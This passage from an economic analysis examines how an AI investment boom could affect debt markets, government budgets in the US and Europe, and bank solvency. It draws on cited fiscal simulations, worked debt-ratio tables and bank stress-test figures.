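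Economists at the BIS warn that excessive optimism about AI could lead to too much investment and riskier loans. If share prices then fell, credit would become harder to get and companies would invest less, which would reduce total spending. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cites industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warns that losses on this lending could add to the harm from a fall in share prices.

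The main concern in the New York Fed's blog is who holds the debt. Insurers, asset managers and pension funds own AI companies' bonds, securities backed by data-centre rents, and private loans to the same industry. If investors lost confidence in AI, all of these could lose value at once, so owning a mix of them would not have spread the institutions' risk. The institutions might then sell other assets to raise cash, as debtors do in Fisher's theory of debt deflation.

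A lender that holds both software loans and data-centre loans has some protection, because the two would normally fail for opposite reasons. If AI replaced ordinary software, it would ruin software companies but fill the data centres. If AI disappointed, data centres would be left half empty but software companies would stay in business. Both kinds of loan could still fail together if AI worked very well but competition pushed its price so low that its producers earned little, much as competing railways went bankrupt in the 1890s while carrying more freight than ever.

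### Governments: faster growth but lower taxes on wages

Governments are the largest debtors, and AI affects their budgets in several ways at once. The table applies the debt-ratio formula to a hypothetical AI boom for a government that owes 100 per cent of GDP and taxes labour income at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent.

| Effect of AI | Change in the debt ratio in a year, percentage points |
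|---|---|
| Money income grows 1 percentage point faster | −1.0 |
| Average interest rate on the debt rises by 0.5 points | +0.5 |
| Labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent | +0.6 |
| Extra benefits for displaced workers cost 0.5 per cent of GDP | +0.5 |
| All of these together | +0.6 |

In this example the debt ratio rises even though the economy grows faster. If prices fell enough that money income grew no faster than before, the government would lose the benefit in the first row, and the ratio would rise by 1.6 points a year.

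#### How much could growth reduce American debt?

In *The silent wager*, a study for the German state development bank KfW, Bales (2026) simulates thirty years of US government debt, which is now 101 per cent of GDP. Bales assumes that each extra 1 per cent of GDP raises tax revenue by about 1.5 per cent, because higher pay moves people into higher tax brackets, and that spending on pensions and health care responds much less.

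| Extra productivity growth a year from AI | Debt in 2056 if interest rates stay the same | Debt in 2056 if interest rates also fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 185% of GDP | – |
| 0.2 percentage points | 161% | 145% |
| 0.4 percentage points | 139% | 113% |

The debt ratio is higher in 2056 than today in every case. Yearly interest payments rise from 3.2 per cent of GDP to 8.0 per cent with no gains from AI, and to 5.8 per cent with the larger gain and unchanged interest rates.

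The right-hand column deserves little weight because it assumes that the interest rate on government bonds falls by 0.3 percentage points for every 0.1 points of extra productivity growth. Bales describes this assumption as an extreme case, and it contradicts the usual theory that faster growth raises interest rates.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) follow the usual theory in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* In their first scenario, AI makes GDP 16 per cent larger after thirty years, and everyone's income rises in proportion. Government debt still rises to about 136 per cent of GDP, which is 39 percentage points below the official forecast of 175 per cent. It would be another 12 points lower if interest rates did not go up.

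The two studies differ on why debt falls. With Bales's assumption about taxes, a 16 per cent larger economy would raise federal revenue by about 1.5 per cent of GDP. Dynan and colleagues use an official estimate of only 0.14 per cent. Three-quarters of the improvement in their scenario comes from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise only with prices, and spending on defence, transport and education falls behind national income.

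Dynan and colleagues doubt that governments would let this happen. Over several decades, Congress has kept federal revenue and most kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP. If voters in a richer country want better roads and larger pensions, or lower taxes, much of the fiscal improvement disappears. Bales likewise notes that tax cuts used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years.

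Job losses would reduce the benefit further. According to the American policy group Third Way, the Budget Lab at Yale University estimates that AI could lower the yearly deficit by 1.6 per cent of GDP, but by only half as much after allowing for job disruption and support for displaced workers. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that even in the lab's most optimistic scenario, the debt only levels off as a share of GDP.

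In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) consider a larger, once-in-a-generation boom that could reduce the deficit from about 6 to 2 per cent of GDP by 2036. But they also identify effects of AI that could together offset more than half of that reduction. These include higher interest rates, lower tax revenue from labour, more spending on defence, and higher pension spending as medical advances let people live longer.

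#### Why European deficits could rise as output grows

European governments depend heavily on taxing wages. Income taxes and social security contributions provide more than half of tax revenue in most of the rich countries Kraemer (2026) compares in *The fiscal consequences of AI*. Not all income tax comes from wages, but a falling labour share would still shrink a large part of the tax base.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models how this could work in the European Union. It divides the economy into private firms and tax-funded services such as schools and hospitals. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 per cent in public services. Each newly automated task initially costs 20 per cent less.

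Output rises by 12 per cent, but if public services grow in line with what people want, the yearly deficit before interest rises by nearly 1 per cent of output. Tax revenue increases in money terms but more slowly than output, because more income goes to lightly taxed capital. Hospitals and schools become relatively more expensive because they are automated more slowly, but this adds less than 0.1 per cent. The deficit increases in all 27 countries, by more than three times as much in Greece and Slovakia as in the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

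If governments instead keep public services as they are, the deficit falls by 1.5 per cent of output. The growth could pay for a 7.3 per cent increase in public services without increasing the deficit, but a richer public would want an 11.3 per cent increase.

A government's debt ratio can fall at first even if its deficit grows, provided nominal GDP rises fast enough. If a government owes 80 per cent of GDP and nominal GDP rises by 12 per cent, the ratio drops to about 71 per cent. An extra deficit of 1 per cent of GDP a year would take about nine years to reverse that drop. If prices fell enough to cancel the rise in nominal GDP, there would be no initial drop.

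Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work, so their estimate leaves out the cost of unemployment. On the other hand, benefits that rise only with prices or wages would shrink relative to the economy, which could offset the larger deficit. The result would be worse if foreigners owned the new machines, because European governments could then tax less of the income. This is a realistic concern because American companies own much of the leading AI technology.

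#### What if the gains fail to arrive?

Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank worries instead that governments will never get the growth. He expects AI to raise efficiency eventually, but thinks that companies will need years to use it well and that it will add to inflation in the meantime. In *AI's productivity gains are years away* (Rogelberg, 2026), Reid describes AI as the hopeful answer to debts that many countries cannot sustain, and warns that much higher long-term interest rates would make those debts unmanageable.

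Interest is already a heavy cost. The IIF estimates that rich countries' governments paid more than $3.5 trillion in a year on their internationally traded bonds, compared with estimated world spending on AI of $2.6 trillion. Higher rates affect a government gradually, as it sells new bonds to replace those that come due. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026) notes that borrowers have been selling more short-term bonds because long-term borrowing has become expensive, so a rise in rates will affect them sooner.

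A government that borrows in its own currency can almost always avoid default, because its central bank can create money to buy its bonds. Higher taxes, spending cuts or inflation are more likely. Inflation would make other people's nominal debts easier to repay, the opposite of what McWilliams predicts. Countries that borrow in a foreign currency such as the dollar cannot create the money they owe, and neither can an individual member of the euro area. If such a country earned much of its income from call centres or outsourced programming, AI could reduce its tax revenue while its foreign debts stayed the same. Argentina had a somewhat similar problem in 1890, when its paper money lost value.

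### How losses could reach banks

Displaced office workers, software companies and weak data-centre operators could default even if the price level were stable or rising. Most would default because their own income fell or the price of one product fell. Whether banks then failed would depend on how much of the loss they bore and how quickly it came.

Mortgages are the most direct link, because banks hold many of them and the sums are large. In 2025 the Federal Reserve tested 22 large banks against a hypothetical recession in which unemployment reached 10 per cent and house prices fell by a third. The banks would have lost about $550 billion on loans and other assets, but their capital would have stayed well above the legal minimum.

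Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would be a comparable shock to jobs. Cognitive occupations make up roughly 60 per cent of American employment, so if nearly one in five of those workers were unemployed, that would be about 11 per cent of the workforce. The Fed's hypothetical recession ends after a couple of years, when people return to work at similar pay. But a programmer whose occupation had permanently shrunk might never earn enough to resume debt payments, and banks could suffer losses for longer than the test assumes. Pay in other jobs would rise strongly in the extreme scenario, however, which would help many other borrowers.

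Banks' links with private credit are less visible. The rating agency Moody's estimated that American banks had lent about $300 billion to private credit funds by mid-2025. The funds' investors would lose money first, so banks' direct losses should be small. A greater danger is that, when other lenders were pulling back, many companies and funds would all draw on bank credit lines that they normally leave largely unused.

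Banks could also lose money on government bonds. A ten-year bond that pays 4 per cent loses about 15 per cent of its market value if yields rise to 6 per cent. A bank gets its money back if it holds the bond until it matures, but it may have to sell at a loss if depositors withdraw their money. Silicon Valley Bank failed this way in March 2023, when American prices were rising by about 5 per cent a year. Disappointing growth from AI and higher interest rates could therefore endanger a bank even if no borrower had defaulted and prices had not fallen.
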